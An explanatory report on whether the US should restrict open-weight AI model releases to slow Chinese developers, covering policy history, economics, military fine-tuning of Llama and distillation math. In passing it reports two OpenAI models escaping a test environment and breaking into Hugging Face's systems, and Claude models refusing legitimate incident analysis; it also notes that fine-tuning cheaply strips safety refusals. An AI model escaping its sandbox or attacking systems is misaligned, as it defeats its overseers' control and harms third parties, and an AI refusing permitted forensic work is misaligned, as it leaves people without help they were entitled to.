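# Restricting US open-weight model releases to slow Chinese catch-up

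## What is an open-weight release, and what would restricting one mean?

An open-weight release publishes a trained AI model's weights so that anyone can download and run the model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. American companies such as Meta and OpenAI have released models this way, and developers in China can download them as easily as anyone else.

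Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* describes a current dispute between the US government and the technology industry over whether American developers should stay free to release the weights of their most advanced models. One argument for limits is that if American releases help Chinese developers catch up, withholding them might preserve the American lead. Federal policy so far leans toward open releases. The AI Action Plan, the White House strategy of July 2025, promotes American open models, as does a bill covered in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

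### What the developer publishes

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is made up largely of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of them until the model can predict and then generate text, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The final weights hold much of what the model has learned. Training takes a great deal of computing power, but copying the weights takes almost none. A copy of the weights, together with the architecture (the design that fixes how the numbers fit together), is the entire working model, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

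With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, the developer keeps the weights private. Users send prompts to the company's servers and get replies, but they never receive the model itself.

An open-source model comes with much more than an open-weight one, though people in this debate often use the terms interchangeably. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes a spectrum from closed models to open-source models, whose developers disclose the training data and training code along with the weights. Open-weight models fall in between. Anyone who downloads one can use and alter it but cannot rebuild it from scratch, because the data and training code stay private. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, complain that "open" therefore often overstates how much a developer has shared. An open-weight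 release gives a rival Chinese lab the finished model, with at most some clues about how to make the next one.

"Release" here means the publication of weights, which can come well after the launch of a hosted service. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and said it would publish the weights on July 27, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026). In between, K3 was available only through Moonshot, which stopped taking new subscribers within days because it ran short of computing capacity. A rule on releases would have applied only to the publication of the weights.

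The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given time, open or closed. OpenAI and Google both publish open-weight models but offer their most capable systems only through hosted services, as Scientific American notes, so their open models are behind the frontier.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. It does not require the weights, so keeping a model closed does not rule it out. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, observes that anyone who can see a model's outputs, including an ordinary paying customer, can turn them into training data.

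The releases that come up most often in this debate are these:

- 2019: OpenAI releases GPT-2, its last open-weight language model for six years, by Data Phoenix's dating.
- 2023: Meta releases Llama and helps to popularize open-weight language models.
- January 2025: the Chinese developer DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model whose quality surprised the world, as Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, recalls.
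- August 2025: OpenAI returns to open weights with gpt-oss, a pair of models in two sizes.
- July 2026: Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model.

### What a downloader can do with it

Anyone can download, inspect, modify and run open models on their own infrastructure, according to an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in their defense. An incident from July 2026, which Brookings recounts, shows several of these freedoms in use. Two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main site where developers post open models. Hugging Face's investigators first asked Claude models, which are closed, for help, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analyzing an attack from launching one. The investigators then got useful answers from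 GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, using a version that the American chipmaker Nvidia had compressed and shared.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can study its architecture and observe its internal calculations as it runs, but the weights don't come with a list of the data used to train them. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organizations should be cautious with such models for this reason.

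Modification mostly means fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of new examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model legal drafting or a new language, but it can also remove the refusals that the developer trained in. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort of removing them as minimal, and add that users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident while fine-tuning it for something else.

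The hardware this takes depends on the model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the smaller of its two models needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has. The larger one has 117 billion weights and runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI work. At the usual two bytes per weight, it would fill 234 gigabytes, but OpenAI compressed more than nine tenths of the weights to roughly a quarter of that size, according to its technical documentation.

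Kimi K3, by contrast, has 2.8 trillion weights, and the download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Holding it in memory would fill about twenty of those 80-gigabyte processors. Anyone can download K3, but few people can run it at home. Most will rent it from a company with the machines, and seven providers were already offering it when Willison wrote on the day of the release. Similarly, the release of a large American model would save a Chinese recipient the cost of training it, but the recipient would still need chips to run it.

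The licenses on open-weight models vary in how much they restrict use. OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software license that allows commercial use and redistribution. Moonshot's terms for K3 are stricter. A company that sells access to models and has total revenue above $20 million over twelve months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Terms like these may bind a large American cloud company that Moonshot could sue, but they do much less to restrain a foreign government. Meta's license prohibited military use of Llama, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted it anyway.

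For policy, the most important property of an open-weight release is that nobody can take it back. Once other people have copied the file, they keep their copies even if the developer deletes the original. A government can still cut off access to a closed model after its release. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company would disable both for every customer. Fortune (2026) reported that about two weeks later the government relaxed the order and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. No order could cut off access to gpt-oss in this way, because its weights have already been released. A limit on releases therefore has to act before publication, and it cannot affect any American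 open-weight model that is already out.

### Four policies that go by similar names

"Restricting open models" can refer to several quite different policies, and so can "keeping American AI from China."

Restricting open-weight releases would mean limiting American developers' ability to publish their models' weights. The limit could be a ban, a waiting period, or an export license, which is government permission to send a controlled item to a foreign country or person. Any of these would be hard to apply to China alone, because anyone can download a publicly posted file. To exclude Chinese users, a developer would have to check each downloader's identity, and an essay on software export bans in Just Security argues that such checks would destroy the core of open access. The checks would also fail as soon as one approved downloader reposted the file. In practice, a rule meant to keep weights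 from Chinese labs would keep them from most Americans too.

The June order against Anthropic falls under a separate policy of limiting foreign access to hosted American models. With hosted models, the government can at least try to distinguish between users. But according to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it had to shut everyone out. According to Harvard Law Review, letting a foreigner send prompts to a model probably does not legally count as exporting it, since the user never receives the weights, but access to the weights probably does count as a release of technology.

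Limits on American use of Chinese models would bind American companies that download or host models like K3, but would not restrict American releases. These limits were the most prominent debate of summer 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft," and Lawfare describes proposals to hold companies liable for hosting Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October the government had imposed no blanket ban and was relying on narrower steps such as procurement bans.

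Opposition to restricting open-weight models may be about Chinese models rather than American releases. Microsoft published a letter, whose other signatories included Nvidia, Meta and Palantir, warning against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models in general (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Tech Policy Press interpreted the campaign as aimed at talk inside the administration of restricting Chinese models. A company may sign such a letter because it builds products on cheap Chinese weights, without having a view on what OpenAI should publish.

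Chip export controls are the oldest of these policies. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, which limits the computing power Chinese labs have for training models and serving them to users. The controls cover hardware, not model weights, but open-weight releases can weaken their effect because a lab that downloads a trained model skips the step that needs the most chips.

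### Competition and misuse as reasons to withhold

That interaction is central to the competitive case for restriction. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that reviewed open models in 2024, laid out the case in *Geopolitical Considerations*. Developers in rival countries can adopt an American open model instead of paying to train their own, and spend the savings on products or further research. They can also learn about architecture and training techniques from it. Those countries' armed forces can run it on their own machines, where no American company will see what they use it for. On this view, each strong release gives away part of the advantage that the chip controls are meant to protect.

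Opponents of restrictions argue that Chinese developers already have other ways to reach comparable capability, including their own open models. Just Security argues that limiting American releases probably could not slow China and would push the rest of the world toward Chinese models, which already account for 41 percent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face. Governments, universities and startups that cannot afford to train a frontier model will build on whatever open models are available, and the country that supplies those models gains influence over standards and security. Brookings calls policies that hold back American open-weight developers the greatest single potential threat to American leadership in AI.

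Both of these arguments are about who leads. Another common reason to withhold weights is to prevent misuse, where someone fine-tunes away the safeguards and uses the model to attack computer networks or help make a pathogen. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found misuse harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to IISD's summary. This concern isn't specific to China. The attacker could be in the United States, and Just Security notes that export controls do little about domestic misuse.

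The two reasons for restricting releases, preventing misuse and slowing Chinese developers, can call for different rules. An American model might be unusually cheap to run and excellent at designing chips, but lack virology knowledge and be poor at hacking. A rule against misuse would allow its release, while a rule meant to slow Chinese developers would block it because they could benefit from those strengths. Another model might be worse than the best Chinese models at nearly everything, but unusually good at planning work with dangerous viruses. Releasing it would do little for China's standing, but could still be a bad idea because of the risk of misuse.

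Misuse and Chinese catch-up also call for different remedies. A developer can reduce the risk of misuse by removing hazardous material from the training data, and can then test what an attacker would get. OpenAI did both with gpt-oss. Before the release, it fine-tuned the larger model on biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, and found that the result stayed below the "high" capability level in its own safety policy. That was a reason to think the release safe from one kind of harm, but the test did not measure what a Chinese lab would gain from the same weights. Filtering out virology would not have made them any less useful for writing code. Delaying a release by six months might preserve a commercial or military lead for that long, but if the model can help someone build a weapon, it can still do so after the delay.

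## Who wants American releases limited, and what are their arguments?

Hardly anyone has asked Washington to limit American open-weight releases purely to stay ahead of China. The proposals of 2023 and 2024 were mainly meant to prevent misuse, with foreign competition as a further reason. In 2026 competition with China became the main concern, but officials threatened to restrict Chinese models rather than American ones.

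### Early proposals and the 2024 review

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for AI legislation. It proposed that companies building sophisticated general-purpose models register with an independent licensing body, and that Congress use export controls to keep advanced models from China and Russia. In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a consultancy that the State Department had hired to study the dangers of advanced AI, advised the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights. Its main reasons were the risks of weapons and of losing control over AI systems.

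In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Hawley came closer to a purely competitive proposal with a bill to ban exports of AI technology to China. The bill also covered imports, joint research and investment, so it would have cut off nearly all AI dealings between the two countries. It did not single out open weights.

The most thorough official treatment is NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). President Biden ordered the review in October 2023, and the agency drew on 332 public comments. It considered several restrictions, including a ban on wide distribution, export controls, licenses for firms that receive weights, and staged releases in which a developer gradually widens access. Among the arguments for restriction, the agency first listed misuse, giving the example of models trained on biological data. It added that limits on specific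 advanced models "could potentially limit the ability of countries of concern" (the government's phrase for adversaries such as China) to build on them and gain a research advantage.

NTIA worried about foreign developers because many American open models in 2024 were more advanced than most of the closed models built in other countries. A developer abroad could therefore gain a lot by downloading one. Leading labs had already used the architecture and training process of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 open model, to build models with roughly the same abilities. NTIA also listed possible military uses, from target recognition to drone swarms. But it called the added risk "unknown" because nobody could say how much American weights would give a foreign military beyond what it could get from its own research. State-backed hackers had also used ChatGPT, a closed model, so adversaries might well use closed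 models even when open ones were available.

NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict open model weights "at this time." It found too little evidence to say either that limits were warranted or that they never would be. It said restrictions would make advanced models harder to study, including for safety, and could push investment and talent to countries with looser rules. And if other countries able to build such models did not restrict them too, "the risks will persist regardless of U.S. policy." The agency wanted the government to monitor open models instead, partly by measuring how long they take to match closed ones, and to keep the option of restricting some classes of models later.

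The comparison behind NTIA's worry has since reversed. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the American institute Ai2, ranked developers by their best models in July 2026. The Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai came third and fifth with open-weight models, while the American companies in the top eight all ranked there with closed models. Chinese developers probably have less reason to want American weights now than in 2024, and NTIA's point about other countries' releases is stronger.

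### Costly technology, free of charge

One competitive argument for limits, which NTIA laid out, is that a release gives rivals an expensive model for free. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) quotes a Stanford estimate that training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model of 2024, took about $170 million worth of computing. A Chinese lab that downloaded the model could avoid that expense and keep its scarce chips for other work.

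How much an American open-weight release helps a Chinese lab depends on what the lab could have built itself or downloaded elsewhere. DeepSeek said that training the base model behind R1 cost only about $5.6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts have doubted DeepSeek's cost claims. Still, a lab that can train models cheaply saves less by downloading one.

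### Free models and the revenue that pays for research

The other competitive argument is that free models reduce the revenue that pays for frontier research. NTIA raised it briefly in 2024, noting a risk that reliance on open models "could reduce incentives for capital intensive research." The best-known version of the argument is a July 17, 2026 post on X by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy who is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI. Ball wrote it the day after Moonshot announced K3. The text survives in the archive of onusoz (2026), an X user who disagreed with it.

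Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist," arguing that they slow AI progress because they "deter further AI capex," the capital spending on chips and data centers that larger models require. He was surprised that people who call themselves accelerationists welcome open models, and suspected that the real appeal is how hard the models are to govern. He thought that if open models dominated, AI would probably stop being a market product and become a kind of "digital public infrastructure" provided by the state. He called this "full AI communism" and "a dystopian hellscape." He recalled that while he was in government, accelerationists had lobbied him to support a federally funded data center costing $10 billion or more, so that startups could train models at a subsidy and then give them away.

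American labs can raise and spend far more than Chinese ones. If that is part of why they lead, anything that cuts their income could shrink that lead. But Ball did not conclude that Washington should limit American releases. He called "ban open source" "one of the dumber motifs of AI policy discussion," and wrote that he might be fine with open weights at K3's level of risk.

Lambert, who favors open models, thinks Ball is right about the economics and explains how the slowdown would work. Strong open models reduce what closed labs can charge above their costs, leaving less profit to invest in the next model. Investors then see the labs as worth less in the long run, so the labs have a harder time raising money. Lambert expects both effects to delay the most powerful systems, but still expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be among the world's most valuable companies.

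Lambert considers the delay good on balance, because cheap models spread AI through the economy and leave less power with a few labs, and a slower frontier gives everyone more time to deal with new capabilities. But he also wants the best models to remain American, and he expects them to, because the United States has larger capital markets and a growing share of profits to invest. Since he says open models shrink both of these sources of money, his views are consistent only if that effect is modest.

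Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics, a think tank, rejects Ball's argument outright. In *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), Stout points out that a good can be free to everyone without the state supplying it, as open-source software has been for decades. Linux replicates much of what Windows and macOS do, and it became the basis of Android and much of the cloud-computing business. Stout also sees a contradiction in Ball's position. Free substitutes do the labs little harm if customers keep paying for the most capable models, and Stout considers it ordinary competition if customers switch because the extra capability was not worth the price.

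Stout's answer to the "communism" charge is convincing, but the supposed contradiction leaves out how long a lab's lead lasts. A frontier model can be valuable and still lose money if rivals catch up fast enough. Suppose a lab spends $2 billion on a model that earns $400 million a month above running costs until an open equivalent takes the business away. An eight-month lead brings in $3.2 billion, enough to pay for the next model, but a four-month lead brings in only $1.6 billion, so the lab loses money even though customers gladly paid for the model. Lambert guesses that K3 cut the gap from six to nine months to roughly three to five.

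Customers do not all switch as soon as an equivalent open model appears. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* observes that open-weight models still cost money to run. Businesses also pay for reliability, security commitments and software that already fits their work. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many models. The study found that in mid-2025 closed models there handled roughly 80 percent of the text, even though they cost about six times as much as open ones.

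In an October 2026 paper, Taboga measures how investors reacted to the two Chinese releases that alarmed them most, using the change in closing prices over a few days around each release.

| | DeepSeek R1 (January 24–27, 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 15–17, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $2.19 | $15 |
| Closed rival's price | $60 (OpenAI o1-preview) | $30 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
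| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| OpenAI (pre-listing futures) | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (pre-listing futures) | no data | −1.8% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | no data | −35.1% |

Developers charge per million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. R1 was so cheap that investors doubted whether AI would need as many chips as they had assumed, and Nvidia's shares fell. K3 was less of a bargain. One standard set of tests cost $2,437 to run with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Claude Fable 5. The companies hurt most in July 2026 were MiniMax and Zhipu, two smaller Chinese labs that also publish open weights and have little else to sell.

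The closed American labs lost much less than the Chinese labs, which is weak evidence that investors did not see K3 as a grave threat to the American labs' income. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where trading may be thin. The July window also overlapped with a general fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, and Taboga does not treat any of the price changes as effects of the releases.

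The period after R1 is more informative, because eighteen months had passed by the time K3 appeared. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later, so spending on AI chips kept growing. On OpenRouter, weekly use of closed models from the four leading American labs grew almost fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion, while their share of use fell from 64 percent to 23 percent. Token counts don't measure revenue, and a lab's margins can shrink even as its usage grows. Some customers did leave, including the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

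Nobody knows how much more companies would have invested without R1, but the record fits Lambert's milder claim, that open models somewhat slow the leading labs, much better than a collapse in frontier investment.

### Would limits on American releases protect that revenue?

Restricting American open-weight releases would probably not let American labs charge much more for their closed models, as long as Chinese developers publish better open models than American ones do. A bank that pays for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and is considering an open model would compare Sol with K3, a Chinese model. It might also look at Inkling, from the American startup Thinking Machines, though Lambert judges it strong but not in K3's class. If a rule had kept Inkling's weights private, the bank could threaten to switch to K3 just as credibly, and OpenAI could charge it no more than before.

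The revenue argument is stronger for restricting an American open model that beats every Chinese one. OpenAI and Anthropic have a reason not to publish such a model, since it would undercut their own products. Nvidia, by contrast, sells chips, and cheap models increase demand for them. It already publishes a family of open models called Nemotron. If it released one as capable as Fable, closed labs would face price pressure that no Chinese model now exerts, and a limit on releases would prevent that. So the revenue argument could justify, at most, a rule for American models that are more capable than the best Chinese open ones.

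To relieve today's pressure, the government would have to discourage Americans from using Chinese models, and Ball predicted that it would. He expected agencies to issue warnings, such as a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible backdoors in Chinese AI, until banks and other regulated businesses avoided Chinese models. Even that would protect revenue only in the United States, because customers in other countries could keep using K3.

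### The dispute of July 2026

The fight that broke out after K3's announcement had a history. In 2025 officials had considered four measures against Chinese models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026):

- The Commerce Department would put Chinese labs on its Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying listed companies without a license.
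- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office would issue an advisory about the labs.
- An executive order would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- New Commerce rules on supply chains would target Chinese open models.

Officials who feared stifling innovation killed all four, but K3 revived the idea. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale. Within hours, Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. Kratsios also defended ordinary distillation as vital to open innovation, and Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes the administration as backing open weights while accusing a Chinese company of theft. The options under discussion included a ban on American cloud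 companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to New York Times reporting summarized in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Stout notes that an Entity List designation alone restricts exports to the listed company but does not stop an American from downloading a public file.

Accounts differ on how far OpenAI and Anthropic encouraged limits on American open-weight releases. A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies proposed a way to ban open-source models. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, publicly accused the closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition." The Times reported that both companies had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. In *OpenAI and Anthropic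 Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*, Palazzolo and Efrati report that the companies shared an agenda. Both wanted government reviews of new models to cover lagging competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI, and both raised alarms about Chinese open models. Those reviews could have affected American open-weight releases, because Meta has published weights before.

OpenAI's public position was friendlier to open models. "Advances in Chinese open-weight models are not an argument against openness," a spokesperson said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), calling instead for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told reporters he had not taken part in any conversations with the administration about banning Chinese open models, though that doesn't rule out conversations involving others at the company.

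One of two letters opposing restrictions came from the Little Tech Association, a new group of almost 200 startups and other technology companies, which wrote to President Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on July 22. According to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*, the letter asked them not to cut off Chinese models and warned that doing so could cripple the next generation of American startups. The group also wanted strong American open models, but its request was about Chinese ones. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) attributes Chinese models' appeal to their price and to uses like the one Hugging Face made of GLM-5.2 in July.

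Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) followed on July 24. The letter, which Microsoft also published, opposes "premature restrictions". Its 25 original signatories included IBM, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, and the letter had 235 signatories by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

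The letter never mentions China. Its signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own, keep prices down, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but hold that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They also ask for shared training data and more computing power for startups and researchers. They defend distillation as a common technique and want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for its unlawful uses, probably in response to the accusations against Moonshot two days earlier. Willison read the letter more broadly, as a defense against any government move to limit open models on safety grounds, which seemed a reasonable precaution after the June order against Fable 5. The wording supports both readings,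 and a signatory could endorse it with only American releases in mind.

Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the Anthropic statement on July 27, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good." His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than America's and use it for military superiority or repression. He argues that this danger is the same whether or not the weights are open, and that the worst case may be a model trained in secret for the Chinese military. A ban on American businesses using Chinese models would shield companies like his from competition, but he wrote that this had never been his goal.

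Amodei asks for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubts the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. He fears that in biology, an attacker with a capable model could quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense would take years.

Amodei's position is consistent with much of the reported lobbying. He rules out a ban on open weights as a category, but not sanctions on a particular Chinese lab over distillation or a testing rule that could block an American release.

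Testing was the only measure in the July dispute that might have affected an American company's decision to publish weights. The sanctions, the Entity List and the proposed limits on cloud companies all targeted Chinese developers or the American firms that deal with them. The Times reported that after the outcry the administration temporarily shelved those plans and turned to making American models more competitive. Its new framework for voluntary government testing before release exempted open-weight models. But officials told AI companies at a meeting on August 4 that they were considering extending the framework to those models, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

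## What can Chinese developers gain from American weights?

A Chinese lab that downloads an American open-weight model can run it, fine-tune it, train it further, copy its design, use it to teach another model, or read its technical report. The savings vary widely. Running the model can save the lab the whole cost of training one, while copying a design that is already in the research literature saves it little.

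### Running and fine-tuning a finished model

Running the model unchanged saves a Chinese lab the most, but the lab gets only the abilities the American developer built in, so it can match that release without surpassing it.

An army that downloads a model can keep its work private. NTIA noted that it can also run the model where network access is limited. Developers have some control over hosted models. OpenAI worked with Microsoft to shut out state-affiliated hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it told NTIA that this would have been impossible if the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware.

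Fine-tuning is a cheap way to add abilities that the original developer did not supply. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Suppose one of the model's weight matrices, W, is 5,000 by 5,000, so it holds 25 million weights. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B is 5,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 5,000. Only B and A change during training, and together they hold 80,000 numbers, about 0.3% as many as W.

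The best-known military case is ChatBIT, a chatbot for intelligence gathering and military questions. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters that six Chinese researchers described it in a June 2024 paper. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The researchers built ChatBIT from a Llama model with 13 billion weights. Reuters identified the model as Llama 2, though some published details fit the first Llama better. Meta called the use unauthorized.

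According to China Brief's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another fine-tuned Llama of the same size, in its developers' own tests. That is a low bar, because Vicuna had no special military training and the tests (BLEU and ROUGE) mostly measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Chinese researchers also complained that Llama lacked military knowledge and was trained on too little Chinese text, so they had to supply the specialist data themselves.

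Two state-owned arms makers have also experimented with Llama 2. Researchers at the aviation company AVIC had it choose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second program made the split-second adjustments. China Brief reports that the combination raised the program's score by roughly 25 to 31 percent in a simulation. Researchers at NORINCO, which makes weapons for the army, used the 70-billion-weight version with simulated troops for training exercises. All of this is research, and it shows that Chinese military institutes used American weights, but not that the models gave them anything a Chinese model of the time could not have.

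### Training on from the published weights

A lab that wants more than a specialist version can continue training the model on billions more words or with extended reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The original developer has already completed the most expensive stage, pretraining on trillions of words.

By DeepSeek's own figures, a lab that could have downloaded a base model as good as its V3 would have skipped about 95 percent of the computing needed to produce the reasoning model R1. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) quotes the company's figure of 2.8 million hours of graphics-processor time for V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that turning V3 into R1 took another 147,000 hours, about 5 percent of the total, worth $294,000 at an assumed $2 an hour.

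Some extensions need even less training. The Chinese startup 01.AI extended the amount of text its Yi models could handle at once from about 4,000 tokens to 200,000. *Yi* (2024) reports that this took 10 billion tokens of extra training, compared with 3.1 trillion in the original run. 01.AI was extending its own weights, but extending another developer's would take about as much training.

The most prominent Chinese project to train American weights further came from DeepSeek in January 2025. It fine-tuned two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 of these were worked solutions that an intermediate version of R1 had produced. Using American weights meant DeepSeek didn't have to pretrain two smaller models, but the reasoning ability came from DeepSeek. It also published the improved Llamas, so Americans could download them too.

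DeepSeek also trained four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models the same way, which allows a rough check on whether it needed Llama. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists scores on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, of 70.0 for the 70-billion-weight Llama version and 72.6 for the 32-billion-weight Qwen version. The Llama version did slightly better on graduate-level science questions, and the two tied on a coding test. Since a Chinese base model less than half the size did about as well, DeepSeek could have managed without Llama by early 2025.

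### Copying the design and reading the report

Copying an architecture saves experiments but almost no computing, because the lab still has to train its own weights from scratch. 01.AI copied the architecture of Meta's Llama, with a few changes, and trained its own weights for Yi, whose two models had 6 billion and 34 billion weights. For example, Llama 2 used a memory-saving form of attention (the mechanism that relates each word to earlier ones) only in its largest version, and 01.AI used it in both Yi models.

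Yi-34B performed about as well as GPT-3.5. *Yi* credits this mainly to carefully filtered data and describes the model's design as standard, tracing it back through Llama and GPT-3 to the 2017 paper that introduced transformers, the architecture behind nearly all language models. 01.AI had run extensive experiments on the architecture and found little reason to change it. Llama's contribution was working code and the assurance that this combination of known parts would train well.

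Like 01.AI, many Chinese labs at first built on Llama or its architecture, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). But Chinese labs had less to copy by the time OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. The larger gpt-oss model is a "mixture of experts." Each of its 36 layers contains 128 small networks but uses only four for any given token, which saves computing. DeepSeek had already published a particularly effective version of this idea in December 2024, as Meinhardt and colleagues note.

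A technical report can save a rival more time than the architecture does, because it can describe what the developers tried and abandoned. DeepSeek's report on R1 gives the training settings. It also describes two failed approaches, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out. A competitor who reads it can avoid spending weeks on either.

OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss seems to have offered Chinese labs less. *OpenAI's gpt-oss is already old news*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines several lessons that AI chatbots had suggested those labs might take from it. One of the techniques was already in wide use, some of the code had been public for months, and Chinese labs were already distilling their own large reasoning models. A developer can publish either a report or weights without the other, so a rule on weights alone would not stop labs from learning from reports.

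### Teaching another model

Distillation lets a lab keep its own architecture. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In the classic form of distillation, training adjusts the student until its probabilities match the teacher's. If T(w) is the teacher's probability for token w and S(w) is the student's, training minimizes the sum, over the whole vocabulary, of

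T(w) × ln( T(w) / S(w) )

This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they diverge.

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, and the text so far is "At sunset the sky turned." The teacher gives "red" a probability of 0.70, "orange" 0.25 and "green" 0.05. The student gives them 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40. The divergence is

0.70 ln(0.70/0.40) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.20) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.40) = 0.392 + 0.056 − 0.104 = 0.344

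A training step then raises or lowers the student's score for each word in proportion to T(w) − S(w). A lab that can see only the teacher's text has to treat the word the teacher happened to write as having probability 1 and all others 0. The table compares the adjustments.

| Next word | Teacher | Student | With all probabilities | If the teacher writes "red" | If the teacher writes "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
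| red | 0.70 | 0.40 | +0.30 | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| orange | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.05 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| green | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.35 | −0.40 | +0.60 |

When the student trains on all the teacher's probabilities, a single step raises its probability for "orange" a little and lowers its probability for "green" a lot. If it trains only on the sampled word "red," the step wrongly lowers "orange." One time in twenty the sampled word will be "green," and the step will raise a probability that is already too high. Over many samples these errors cancel, and the average adjustment equals the one in the fourth column. But each sample requires another run of the teacher, and real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens or more.

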